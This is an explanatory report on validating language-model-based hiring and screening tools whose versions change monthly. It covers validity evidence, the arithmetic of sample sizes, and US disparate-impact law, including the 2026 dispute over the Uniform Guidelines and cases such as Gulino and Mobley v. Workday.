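# Validating selection procedures that keep changing after they are validated

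## Validation studies and the ways a procedure changes afterwards

A selection procedure is any test, score, screen or interview that an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) issued jointly with three other federal agencies, cover promotion, demotion, retention and licensing as well as hiring. In 2019, the Labor Department's office for federal contractors, OFCCP, listed interviews, credit checks, reference checks and evaluations of an applicant's voice as examples alongside aptitude tests, and it treated screening tools built on artificial intelligence the same way. Recruiting, such as advertising a job, is not a selection procedure, but using software to rank the people who apply is.

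Validating a procedure means gathering evidence that its scores relate to the job in the way the employer assumes. Industrial-organizational psychologists, who study people at work, have their own professional standard for this, the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*. Their American society, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), publishes the *Principles*, and the American Psychological Association approved the fifth edition in 2018.

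An employer in the United States may have to prove that its tests work, usually because they have an adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group than for another. Under the four-fifths rule, a rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, so rates of 15% and 20%, a ratio of 0.75, would qualify. The EEOC guidelines do not require a validity study where a procedure has no adverse impact. Their legal force is now in dispute because the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of federal discrimination law, but the field still uses the vocabulary the agencies set down in 1978.

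### Three kinds of validity evidence

Criterion-related validity is evidence that scores predict performance. The researcher correlates the scores with a criterion, which is a measure of job performance such as supervisor ratings. This correlation, r, is called the validity coefficient. It is 0 when scores and performance have no linear relation and 1 when they have a perfect positive linear relation. For example, a call center could give every new agent a problem-solving test, set the results aside, and check six months later whether the agents with higher scores got better ratings.

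Content validity is evidence that a test samples the work of the job, as a typing test does for typists. If a call center asked applicants to answer three real customer complaints, the evidence would be a job analysis showing that answering complaints is an important part of the job and that these three are representative. The employer can gather this evidence without waiting for performance ratings.

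Construct validity is evidence that the procedure measures a trait the job needs. An employer that wants its support agents to be patient would have to show that patience matters in the work and that its questionnaire measures patience rather than, say, a willingness to give flattering answers. To test the questionnaire, a researcher might check whether its scores agree with established measures of patience and with what colleagues report.

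Under the guidelines, an employer may rely on any of the three. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, the psychologist Samuel Messick objected to treating them as separate types that can substitute for one another. He called that view "fragmented and incomplete" and proposed a single, broader theory of construct validity that also covers the social consequences of using a score. This old dispute is mostly about how to organize the evidence. There is little disagreement that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted and used, not of the test itself. Messick wrote of validating inferences, and OFCCP defined validity as the extent to which evidence supports accurate inferences from a score "for a particular employment selection purpose".

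A typing test may be well supported for hiring transcribers but worthless for hiring their managers. The agencies behind the EEOC guidelines warned that evidence good enough to justify using a score as a pass/fail screen may not be enough to justify ranking people by it. *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools* (Tippins, Oswald and McPhail, 2021) applies the same reasoning to video interviews and online games. Each format can measure many different traits, so nobody can call the format valid in general. A vendor's "validated" label is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the job, the applicants and the decision. OFCCP refused to accept such labels as evidence.

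### An employer with a scoring model

A hypothetical employer has 12,000 applicants a year for customer-support jobs. It rents a scoring tool from a vendor. The tool uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) to give each application a numerical score, following written instructions called a prompt. The employer interviews the top 20%, or 2,400 people, and hires 600 of them, about 50 a month. Supervisors rate each hire at six months.

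Employers usually buy such a tool for its speed. Tippins and colleagues describe a company that received 500,000 résumés a year for its sales jobs. Spending one minute on each would have taken more than 1,000 staff days.

Before relying on the score, the employer ran a criterion-related study. It hired 400 people without using the score, had the model score their applications, and compared those scores with the six-month ratings. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval of about 0.16 to 0.34. Hiring 400 people at 50 a month took eight months, and the last ratings arrived six months later, so the study took about 14 months.

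A correlation of 0.25 leaves about 94% of the variation in ratings unexplained, but it can still be useful when there are many applicants and few places. If scores and ratings follow a normal distribution, and the correlation holds across the whole applicant pool, then applicants in the top fifth by score would perform, on average, about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. Roughly 64% of them would do better than the median applicant, compared with 50% of applicants chosen at random.

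The employer had little choice but to validate the procedure by correlating its scores with job performance, which takes more people and time than the other kinds of evidence. A content argument needs a test that resembles the work, and filling in an application form is unlike dealing with an angry customer. A construct argument needs a named trait, but the model gives each text a single score, and what that score measures depends on the prompt and the model's training.

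### What can change after the study

The 400 scores came from one version of the procedure. A version is a fixed combination of model, prompt, settings, inputs, scoring rule and cutoff. An update is any change to one or more of these, whoever makes it. This vendor updates the procedure monthly.

In the 1980s, many multiple-choice tests moved from paper to computer. Tippins and colleagues recount that psychologists first worried about whether the two forms were equivalent. Over time, researchers learned which features of a test made a difference, and they could do so because neither form changed while they studied it. A language model that scores applications has more parts that can change, and several parties can change them.

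| What changes | Who makes the change | Would the employer notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining: fitting the model again on newer applications and outcomes | The vendor | Only if the vendor announces it |
| Fine-tuning: further training of an existing model on examples of the task | The vendor, sometimes with the employer's data | Probably, if the employer supplied the examples; otherwise no |
| A prompt edit | The vendor, or an administrator on the employer's side | Someone on the staff knows about an in-house edit, but may not think of it as changing a test |
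| A new base model | The provider that builds the general-purpose model under the vendor's tool | Often not, and the vendor itself may miss it |
| A new cutoff | Usually the employer | Yes |
| New inputs, such as an extra question or a newly included résumé field | The employer or the vendor | Yes for its own form; not always for what the software takes from it |
| Different applicants, with the version fixed | Nobody in particular | The numbers are visible, the mix much less so |
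| A different job, with the version fixed | The employer's managers, often gradually | Managers would; the people who run hiring may not |

A change of base model is probably the most worrying kind, because it can alter every score while everything the employer can inspect stays the same. Many vendors do not build their own language models. They send the application and the prompt to another company's model, and when that company, the provider, retires the model, the vendor has to move to another. A vendor can also move without deciding to, because some providers offer a general model name that always leads to the current release. A vendor who uses that name gets a new release on the day the provider switches to it.

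The employer in the example would have difficulty noticing these changes because it interviews the top 20% of applicants whatever their scores. If a new base model gave everyone ten more points, the employer would still hold 2,400 interviews and have 600 offers accepted each year. With a fixed passing score, the number of interviews would rise sharply and somebody would ask why. The membership of the top 20% can still change considerably. Suppose that scores from two successive versions correlate at 0.9, which most people would call close agreement. About a quarter of the applicants in the top fifth under the old version would fall outside it under the new one, so about 50 of the 200 interview places in a typical month would go to different people.

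Employers therefore depend on vendors to tell them about changes, and vendors have a poor record of disclosure. Tippins and colleagues judge that many AI-based selection tests, perhaps most, lack adequate documentation of how they were developed. They cite a study by Raghavan and others, which examined the claims of 18 vendors and found them in general "not particularly forthcoming about their practices". This evidence dates from 2020 and 2021 and covers how the tools were developed, not how they were updated. Vendors who documented little about the first version of a tool probably haven't documented more about later versions.

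A careful vendor will test a retrained model before releasing it, but that test is not the same as validation. In machine learning, developers fit a model on a training set and then check its predictions on separate data, the test set. This check shows only how well the model predicts the chosen outcome, which may not be job performance. Tippins and colleagues list supervisor ratings and sales figures among the outcomes in use, but also judgments about who is a "good" employee and interim results such as whether an applicant went forward to the next stage. If a model accurately predicts which applicants past recruiters liked, that accuracy is not evidence of how well those applicants did the job.

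Changes made by the employer are easier to see but also easier to dismiss. The validation study supported a particular use of the scores, and moving the cutoff from the top 20% to the top 10% is a different use, even though the scores stay the same and a manager could reasonably feel that the test hasn't changed. The stricter cutoff rejects people who would have got an interview under the old one, and it may reject more of them from one group than from another. The agencies behind the EEOC guidelines wanted cutoffs normally to reflect acceptable proficiency in the workforce, so the employer needs a separate justification for the new cutoff.

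The last two rows of the table describe changes that happen without an update. If applicants start writing their applications with chatbots, polished prose no longer distinguishes between them, and a score that rewards it becomes less useful. If the employer moves its support work from telephone to chat, the ratings begin to reflect a different skill. Statisticians call such changes drift, and they can mean that a validation study's findings no longer hold even though the version is the same.

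### Why a monthly version cannot have its own study

The obvious remedy is to repeat the study for each version, using the people hired under it. Simple arithmetic rules this out.

Suppose that a new version is as good as the one in the original study, so that the true correlation is 0.25. A researcher wants enough hires for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, using the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. That chance is the study's power. The standard calculation first converts the correlation to a scale on which its sampling error is nearly constant (Fisher's transformation), where 0.25 becomes 0.2554. The required number of people is then

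n ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.2554)² + 3 ≈ 123.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The study needs about 123 people, and a version used for one month yields 50.

With 50 people, the power is about 42%, so a good version would fail its validation study more often than it passed. An observed correlation of 0.25 would have a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.49, which includes values for both a useless score and an excellent one. The observed correlation would have to be about 0.28 or more to reach significance. That is higher than the true value of 0.25, so the versions that passed would tend to look better than they are.

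Even 123 is an optimistic figure. The correlation of 0.25 is only the original study's estimate, and if the true value is 0.16, the bottom of the study's interval, the same calculation gives about 304 people, or six months of hiring. Everyone hired under a working version has also scored in the top fifth, which shrinks the correlation observed among them (range restriction). And a significant result would show only that the correlation is above zero. An employer deciding whether to accept an update presumably wants to know whether the new version is worse than the old one, which usually takes even more data.

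The study is also slow, because supervisors rate people six months after they are hired. The last ratings for people hired in January come in at the end of July, by which time the vendor has released six more versions. Even if 50 people were enough, the employer would not learn until August whether it should have used the January version.

The employer could ask the vendor to keep each version for three months. That would bring in 150 hires, enough by the simple calculation, but the ratings would not be complete until the end of the ninth month. By then, the employer would have used two newer versions and be about to get a third. It could instead pool the hires from six monthly versions and get 300 people. The correlation would then describe a blend of six procedures, and whether it holds for any one of them depends on how alike they are, which nobody has tested. As long as each version lasts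 one month and brings in 50 people, the employer cannot validate a single version on its own hires.

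## What employment law asks when a validated procedure changes

No federal statute requires an employer to run a new validation study each time it updates a test. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, lets employers choose their own procedures and makes them justify a procedure only after someone has shown that it disadvantages one group more than others. If an employer updates its test every month, an applicant rejected in March can challenge the version used that month, but the employer's only validation study may cover a version retired the year before.

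### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

Title VII forbids employers to treat people differently because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that it also covers practices that treat everyone alike but exclude one group more than others. Duke Power had required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither had a significant relation to performance in the jobs, and both kept out black workers disproportionately. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, and the Supreme Court held that the workers did not need to prove any. Congress wrote this kind of claim, called disparate impact, into the statute in 1991, at 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k). A case has three steps:

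1. The applicant must show that the employer uses "a particular employment practice" that causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. One of the employer's own earlier versions might be that alternative.

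Validation matters at the second step, where the employer must demonstrate that its test is job related. The statute does not mention validation, but employers usually prove job relatedness with a validity study. The statute defines "demonstrate" as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion, so an employer that offers no evidence loses at this step.

An applicant needs much less data than the employer does. The hypothetical employer in the call-center example has 1,000 applicants a month. Suppose they divide into two equal groups, and 114 people from one group and 86 from the other reach the top fifth. The ratio of the two rates is 0.75, and a gap this large would appear in only about 3% of months if the version favored neither group. An applicant could therefore make a respectable case at the first step from one month of one version. The employer would have to answer with the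 ratings of that month's 50 hires, who are too few to show whether the version is valid. Equal groups are the easiest case for the applicant. If one group made up only a tenth of the pool, the same ratio in a single month could easily be chance.

### What the 1978 guidelines provide about change

Title VII does not define "job related", so for decades courts and employers have relied largely on the EEOC guidelines to interpret it. The agencies wrote them for tests that stayed the same for years, but several provisions are relevant to updates.

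| Section | Rule | Consequence for a model that changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | An employer may keep using a validated procedure until it "should reasonably be reviewed for currency" | A study has no fixed expiry date |
| 5E | Employers should administer and score procedures under standardized conditions | An update in the middle of a hiring round is a problem in itself |
| 5J | An employer may continue with an incompletely supported procedure if it has substantial evidence and a study under way | An update can go into use before its own study ends, on conditions |
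| 5K | There are "no absolutes" on when a study is out of date | Someone has to make a judgment and defend it |
| 7A–7D | An employer may borrow another user's or a publisher's study, but stays responsible | The vendor's evidence must fit the version and job in question |
| 9A | Reputation, marketing and testimonials are no substitute for evidence | A familiar product name proves nothing about this month's model |

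Section 5E has the most immediate practical effect. If the vendor changes the model on the 15th, people who applied for the same opening on the 14th and the 16th are scored by different versions. The employer can avoid this by switching versions only between hiring rounds, or by rescoring everyone in the round with one version.

Section 5J, which covers interim use of a procedure that is not yet fully validated, is a poor fit for one that changes faster than anyone can study it. The employer must already have substantial evidence of validity, and its study must be able to supply the rest "within a reasonable time". If the study then fails to show validity, the employer has no defense for the interim period. That could work for a vendor that moves to a new base model once and keeps it for a year. With monthly updates, each version would be replaced before its study ended, so the employer would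 always be relying on interim use. The agencies also wrote of an employer that may "continue the use" of a procedure, which doesn't easily describe a newly released version. Where a study is not technically feasible, section 6B says the employer should modify the procedure to eliminate the adverse impact or justify the procedure in some other lawful way.

Under Section 5K, an employer deciding whether a validation study is outdated should consider "all circumstances", including the validation strategy and changes in the labor market and the job. The agencies did not list changes in the procedure itself, so the section has no specific rule for procedures that change after validation.

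On a lenient reading, the omission matters little because the word "including" only introduces examples. An update to the procedure is then one more circumstance to weigh, and the phrase "no absolutes" is evidence against any rule that a study stops counting once the procedure is revised. Test publishers were already issuing new editions and parallel forms in 1978, so the agencies could have asked for a new study of each one if they had wanted it.

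Section 5K can be read more strictly, because its opening words refer to validity shown for "a particular selection procedure". On this reading, the agencies listed the ways a study of that procedure can become outdated. They had no reason to list changes to the procedure itself, because a changed procedure is a different one that has not been studied yet. Section 9A supports this reading, since it specifically rules out "assumptions of validity based on a procedure's name". An employer makes that assumption if it relies on last year's study because the product still has the same name.

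The stricter reading explains the text better, especially why the drafters mentioned the job and the labor market but not the most obvious third item, the selection procedure itself. Taken to its limit, though, it would require a new study after someone fixed a typo in the prompt. That would be absurd for a paper test and a little less absurd for a language model, whose scores can shift when a prompt is reworded, but nobody could run a hiring program that way.

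The provisions on borrowed studies offer a workable middle position. Under section 7B, an employer may rely on a criterion-related study done elsewhere if the study clearly demonstrates that the procedure is valid and the people studied do substantially the same major work as those in the employer's job. The study must also have examined test fairness for the race, sex and ethnic groups that matter in the employer's labor market, although an employer that cannot investigate fairness itself may use a study without that part for the time being. Even when a study meets these conditions, section 7D bars the employer from relying on it if other variables are "likely to affect validity significantly".

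An employer could treat its own 400-person study as one borrowed for a later version of the procedure. The question would then be whether the update was likely to affect validity significantly. The agencies had in mind a test moving between workplaces, so applying their approach to a test that changes within one workplace is an argument by analogy. It gives the employer a question it can investigate, and in practice the employer would need to do so under either reading of 5K. Even on the lenient reading, it must find out how much the scores changed before it can weigh the update as a circumstance.

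In Section 7A, the agencies warned users that they are themselves responsible for compliance, although publishers have a professional obligation to supply validity evidence. Before acquiring a procedure, an employer should make sure that the information needed to support its validity exists and that the vendor will provide it. For a tool that is updated monthly, one validation report at the time of purchase is not enough, and the contract also has to cover validity information for every later version.

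### The federal government's change of position in 2026

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, wrote its opinion against the guidelines in June 2026, at the request of the EEOC's chair. In its view, the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race so that their numbers look right, and government may not pressure them to do that. It proposed three corrections:

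- Business necessity is a low bar. A practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and selection procedures such as aptitude tests are presumptively job related.
- Applicants must show, from the complaint onward, that the particular practice caused the disparity, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- Applicants must also prove that an available alternative would cause less disparity and serve the employer equally well, with cost taken into account.

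On this view, it is enough that a tool plausibly scores something relevant to the job, even after its underlying model changes. An employer would therefore hardly ever need a validity study, and an update would rarely raise a legal question.

The office also attacked the guidelines' paperwork requirements. It counted 34 "essential" documentation items for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. The items include a full description of every criterion, the means and standard deviations of the scores, and any statistical adjustment for range restriction. The complaint has some merit for procedures that keep changing. Twelve versions a year, each with a full criterion-related report, would require 408 items, most of them identical from month to month because the job and the ratings had not changed. This repetition is a reason to document the changes separately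 from the rest, but it does not justify letting employers skip the evidence.

The legal argument is weaker at the points that matter here. The office's standard of a "reasonable" way to serve a "valid" interest comes from *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 Supreme Court case about housing. But Congress stated in the 1991 act that it meant to codify job-relatedness and business necessity as the Court had explained them in *Griggs* and other decisions before 1989. The third correction fits the statute even less well, because the statute joins the second and third steps with "or". An applicant wins if the employer fails to prove job-relatedness, whether or not anyone has identified an alternative. The office would require an alternative for liability in every case.

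Two agencies have acted on the opinion or are preparing to. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations through an interim final rule, with 60 days for public comment. It kept the requirements that federal hiring practices be job related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. The rule took effect on July 31, 2026. In *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, the employment-law firm NT Lakis expects the rule to have little practical effect on private employers.

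The EEOC's plans matter more to employers. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes two proposals. One would rescind the interpretive part of the guidelines, including the validation framework, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The other would rescind the recordkeeping requirements, but the agenda listed it only as a proposed rule, which has to go through public comment. If the first took effect before the second, employers would still have to keep validation records but would have no official standard for what counts as validation.

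The EEOC has sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. By early December, the month projected for a final rule had passed with no sign of one. Because the signals conflict, anyone who needs to know whether the guidelines are still in force should look for a final rule in the Federal Register. DirectEmployers (2026), an association of employers, reported that on June 24, two weeks after the Justice Department's opinion, the White House regulatory office renewed the guidelines' paperwork approval unchanged until June 2029. National Law Review says the government's review website posted an approval in June and corrected it within days, but does not say which approval, so the renewal should be checked too.

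In January, before the opinion came out, ERE's *What Happens to AI Hiring When the Uniform Guidelines Disappear?* (2026) reported that SIOP, the society for industrial-organizational psychologists, had warned that rescission could weaken merit-based hiring and unsettle the standards employers use to defend their decisions. A group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, responded to the opinion on July 1. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Husch Blackwell, summarizes their statement. The officials argued that a presumption of job-relatedness contradicts the terms of Title VII, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci v. DeStefano* that no other justice joined. They also worried about AI tools, calling disparate-impact law "one of the few legal guardrails" on automated hiring decisions, and thought the opinion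 would let employers use screening tools without validating them against the job.

### What binds a court

Courts must follow the statute and the Supreme Court's decisions interpreting it. As Husch Blackwell notes, an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel does not amend Title VII, override precedent or bind federal judges. It does guide federal agencies, so the government may bring fewer cases. Applicants can still sue, and state agencies can enforce state laws.

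The guidelines never bound the courts either, because Congress did not give the EEOC power to issue binding rules on what Title VII prohibits. Their influence has always depended on judges' willingness to follow them. In 1975 the Supreme Court gave an earlier edition "great deference". In *Loper Bright* (2024) it told courts to decide for themselves what the best reading of a statute is, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive.

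National Law Review considers it unclear whether judges will keep using the guidelines' validation principles after a rescission. They probably will for some time, because the principles appear throughout past decisions and judges need some method for deciding whether a test is job related. An employer that planned on the Justice Department's version instead would be betting that the Supreme Court will adopt it before anyone sues.

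### Whether each version is a separate practice

An applicant has to identify a particular employment practice. For a tool with twelve versions a year, that practice could be the whole tool or a single version. If each version is its own practice, the applicant has only one month of selection rates and the employer has only one month of hires. If the tool is a single practice, both can combine their data across versions, but the combined data can obscure a bad version or make a good one look bad. The Office of Legal Counsel's demand for strict proof of causation would presumably favor treating each version as a separate practice.

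*Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) is the Supreme Court's most detailed review of a validation study. A North Carolina paper mill required two tests for its skilled jobs. Shortly before trial, it hired a psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a study in which plant officials compared test scores with supervisors' rankings in ten groups of jobs. The Court wrote that studies controlled by an interested party during litigation need careful examination, though it did not reject this one for coming late. It found the study inadequate for other reasons. The supervisors had ranked people by a vague standard, and the study covered mainly experienced white workers in jobs near the top of the mill's promotion ladders, while the mill used the tests to screen people for entry to those ladders.

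The mill in the case used two supposedly interchangeable forms of the Wonderlic test, Form A and Form B. In four groups of jobs, scores on one form correlated significantly with performance and scores on the other did not. The Court called the overall findings an "odd patchwork of results" and would not accept them as support for the whole testing program. In groups so small, chance could easily produce such a pattern even if the forms were equivalent. But the company had the burden of proof, and it could not meet that burden by calling the forms interchangeable. Similarly, a vendor who describes a new model as equivalent to the old one has not shown that it is.

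*Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010) concerned the repeated use of an unchanged test. More than 26,000 people took a written exam for firefighter jobs in 1995, and over the next six years the city repeatedly drew candidates at random from those who scored 89 or above. The city argued that applicants had to challenge the cutoff soon after it announced the results. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that applicants could challenge each use of the cutoff to fill a class. An employer may therefore have to defend a procedure each time it uses it to screen applicants, even if the procedure is old and unchanged.

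*Gulino v. Board of Education* comes closest to a decision on successive versions. In 1996, black and Latino teachers in New York City challenged tests that the state required for a teaching license. The city's school board argued that the state had imposed them, but in 2006 a federal appeals court held that the board could be liable as the employer. The state meanwhile kept replacing its test, and the trial judge examined each one on its own evidence:

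| Test | Introduced | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Arts and Sciences Test, first version | 1993 | Unlawful: not properly validated (2012) |
| Liberal Arts and Sciences Test, second version | 2004 | Unlawful: not properly validated (June 2015) |
| Academic Literacy Skills Test | 2013 | Lawful: job related (August 2015) |

The judge ruled against the first version, then assessed the second on its own record and ruled against that too. The developer had built both on the premise that teachers should know the liberal arts, without first establishing what teaching required. The judge upheld the literacy test because she accepted that it measured reading and writing skills that the state's teaching standards demanded. The board lost over the first version eight years after the state had withdrawn it. *Gulino* therefore shows that a judge will assess versions separately when the differences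 matter, and that an employer can owe money for a version that has been withdrawn. It does not establish that a prompt edit creates a new practice, because the revisions in that case were major and about a decade apart.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California, points toward the broader definition. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and received no offers. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. If that theory holds, a vendor could be liable for discrimination caused by its own updates.

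In May 2025 the judge let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join the age claim. Workday objected that its customers used different features in different ways, but she treated its AI recommendation system as a common policy, at least at that stage. In July 2025 she included people screened with HiredScore, a product that Workday had acquired the year before and described as separate technology. None of these rulings decided whether any tool discriminated, and a court can still divide such a group after seeing the evidence. For now, the group is broad enough to include people screened by different products, and therefore by different versions of the same product.

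Much of the 2026 dispute over the guidelines does not affect Mobley's age claim, because the guidelines do not cover age discrimination and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age claims out of its opinion. Age claims also have a separate defense, in which the employer must show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. This is easier than proving business necessity.

The cases are consistent if what counts as one practice depends on whether the differences matter to the claim. Applicants will tend to argue that all versions of a tool are one practice, and employers that each version is a separate one. But an employer that wants to defend this year's version with an old study will need to argue that the current version is the same as the one studied. The 1991 act could settle some of these disputes, because it lets a court treat an employer's whole decision process as one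 practice if its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". Congress was thinking of the parts of a hiring process, such as a test and an interview, not successive versions. Still, an employer that cannot tell which version scored which applicant would struggle to argue that a court should look at each version separately.

### What an employer must be able to reconstruct

An applicant has up to 300 days to file a charge with the EEOC in most states, and 180 days elsewhere. Someone whom the January version screened out on January 15 could file as late as November 11, when the employer would be using the tenth version after it. A lawsuit comes later still. To defend the January decision, the employer would need to know:

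- which version scored the applicant, including the exact base model, prompt, settings, scoring rule and cutoff;
- what the model received, which may differ from what the applicant submitted if the software extracted only some fields;
- the score, the decision that followed, and whether a person overrode it;
- how many people from each group applied and passed under that version;
- what evidence of job-relatedness the employer had when it began using the version, and how it had compared that version with the one in its study.

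The last item is easy to neglect. A test the employer runs after a complaint can still help, as *Albemarle* shows, but a court will be more skeptical of it than of one run before the release. With a hosted language model, a later test may also be impossible, because once the provider retires the base model, nobody can rescore the January applications with the January version. Even while the model is available, it may give the same application a slightly different score on a second run. The employer therefore has to store the original scores as well as the instructions for producing them.

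Ordinary retention periods are too short for this purpose. Private employers must generally keep personnel records for one year, and records relevant to a charge or lawsuit until it ends, according to *What's new in U.S. employment reporting requirements*, by the law firm Reed Smith. The call-center employer's validation study took 14 months. If the employer had deleted each application after a year, it would have lost the first hires' applications before the last ratings came in. The employer should keep the study's data at least as long as any later version of the procedure depends on the study, plus the time in which someone could bring a claim. National Law Review warns that the end of a recordkeeping rule would not excuse an employer that destroyed evidence it needed for litigation.

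The same article advises employers to conduct their analyses through lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege may protect the results. But an employer generally cannot use a validation study in its defense and also withhold it from the other side, so it needs to decide early which analyses to use as evidence and which to treat as legal advice.

The vendor and the model's provider will hold much of the record, and the employer may have only a list of names and scores. Applicants have also begun to ask what went into a score. In January 2026, job seekers sued the vendor Eightfold AI under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets people see and dispute background reports about them. According to ERE, they allege that Eightfold compiled secret dossiers on candidates to predict their success. The company denies that it scrapes social media. If courts accept that such scores are consumer reports,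 an applicant could demand to see and correct the data behind a particular score, and someone would have to be able to find that data.

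## Defining the procedure and classifying its changes

Whether the employer's 400-person study still counts as evidence after an update depends on whether it validated the exact version that produced the scores, the design behind that version, or the vendor's routine for producing new versions.

### Three accounts of what the study validated

On the version view, every version is a new procedure and needs its own evidence. The argument has three premises. First, a validity study supports conclusions about the scores that went into it. Second, the whole version, from the model to the cutoff, determines those scores and the decisions that follow. Third, an update to any part can change any score in ways nobody can predict by reading the update. On this view, a study of the January version therefore provides no evidence about the February one.

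The last premise is largely true of language models, but the first is too narrow. The employer already applies its study to applicants who were not in it, assuming that they resemble those who were. If evidence can carry over to similar people, it can also carry over to similar scoring, provided somebody checks how similar the scoring is. The version view is hard to apply even to a single version, because a hosted language model can score the same application differently on two runs. A defender can reply that a version is a fixed pattern of scores, including the noise, and that the study covered that pattern. That seems right, but it implies that the same evidence can support two sets of scores that differ slightly.

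On the specification view, a selection procedure is defined by its specification, which states what it measures, what materials it uses and how it is scored. The validation study supported a claim about some quality of the applicants. Versions with the same specification measure that quality in the same way, so the evidence for the claim applies until the specification changes. Psychologists treat a typing test this way when they replace the passage that applicants type.

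The weak premise is that the specification determines what a version measures. A typing test's rules determine the score almost completely, since anyone can count words and errors, but the score from a scoring prompt depends mostly on the model. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave an older and a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Opus the same two dozen conference papers, review form and instructions. The older version put 82% of the papers on the accept side of the scale and the newer one put 12% there, although the written specification had not changed. A defender can add the model to the specification, which brings back the version view, or can treat "measures the same thing in the same way" as a claim that needs testing. Testing is more useful, and the call-center employer has to do it anyway because nobody has named the trait its tool measures.

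On the rule view, the employer adopted a rule for updating the model, rather than the January model itself. The rule might be "every month, fit the model to the last two years of ratings, try it on hires held back from the fitting, and release it if it does no worse than the current version". If the rule stays fixed and the versions it produced in the past predicted performance, the next version probably will too. Manufacturers reason this way when they validate a production process and then test samples from each batch.

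Defining the procedure as the rule that produces each version is the most natural account of a model that its vendor retrains on schedule. But a study of one version is a sample of one from the rule's output, so the employer would need several such studies to know how much the versions vary. A good average across versions also doesn't help an applicant whom a bad version rejected, and the *Gulino* judge assessed each teaching test on its own record. The rule can include a release test to screen out bad versions, and statisticians can sometimes bound how often such a test lets one through. But the employer's rule has to cover every change, and it doesn't cover the provider replacing the base model without telling anyone.

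### Four hard cases

If an administrator corrects "aplicant" to "applicant" in the prompt, the sensible response is to rescore some stored applications and check whether any scores changed. That is less than the new study the version view would require, but more than the specification view, which would require nothing. Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review*, paid OpenAI $25 to have GPT-5.2 score about 1,200 applicants' statements for a Purdue University research program. At that price, rescoring all 400 applications from the validation study would cost about $8.

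The version view best handles a provider's unannounced model change. An employer that relied on the written specification or on its updating rule would carry on as before. Whichever view the employer prefers, it has to find out that the change happened.

Retraining on last year's hires can cause two problems, although it looks harmless under both the specification view and the rule view because the inputs, the algorithm and the outcome stay the same. First, all 600 of those hires scored in the top fifth under an earlier version, so they give the new model no examples of people who scored lower. Second, if the vendor adds the 400 people from the validation study to the training data, the employer can no longer use them to test the new model, because its predictions will look accurate for people whose ratings it was trained on.

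When the cutoff moves, the original study is more helpful than usual because the employer hired those 400 people without using the score. About 40 of them scored between the top 10% and the top 20%, so the employer can look up how well these people, whom a stricter cutoff would reject, performed on the job. The sample is small, but using it is better than assuming how they would perform.

These cases support the specification view most, but only in a weaker form. An unchanged design is a reason to expect that the evidence still applies, but the employer then has to confirm that it does using the new version's scores. The EEOC guidelines treat a borrowed study in a similar way. The version is still the right unit for keeping records.

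### The objection that tests were never fixed

A psychologist could object that none of this is new. Publishers have long issued alternate forms, which are different sets of questions meant to be interchangeable. They write the forms from one blueprint, with the same number of questions on each topic, similar difficulty and the same time limit. They then equate them, which means working out what score on one form corresponds to a given score on the other. To do this they give the forms to comparable groups, or include some of the same questions in both. The simplest method matches averages and spreads:

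score on B = mean of B + (SD of B / SD of A) × (score on A − mean of A)

If Form A has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 5, and Form B has a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 6, then a 35 on Form A is one standard deviation above the mean and corresponds to a 34 on Form B.

In a computer-adaptive test, the computer chooses each question according to the applicant's earlier answers, so two applicants for the same job may have hardly any questions in common. The way a test is delivered can also change. Tippins and colleagues note that when applicants began to take tests on phones as well as desktop computers, psychologists had to ask again whether the versions were equivalent.

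All of these programs hold the scoring constant. An alternate form has new questions, but the publisher fixed the correct answer to each in advance. An adaptive test draws on a bank of questions whose difficulty the publisher has estimated from many people's answers, and the rules for choosing and scoring them are the same for every applicant. Retraining a model changes the scoring, even though applicants fill in the same form as before. The publisher of Form B can also show an auditor its answer key, but a new model has no key to inspect.

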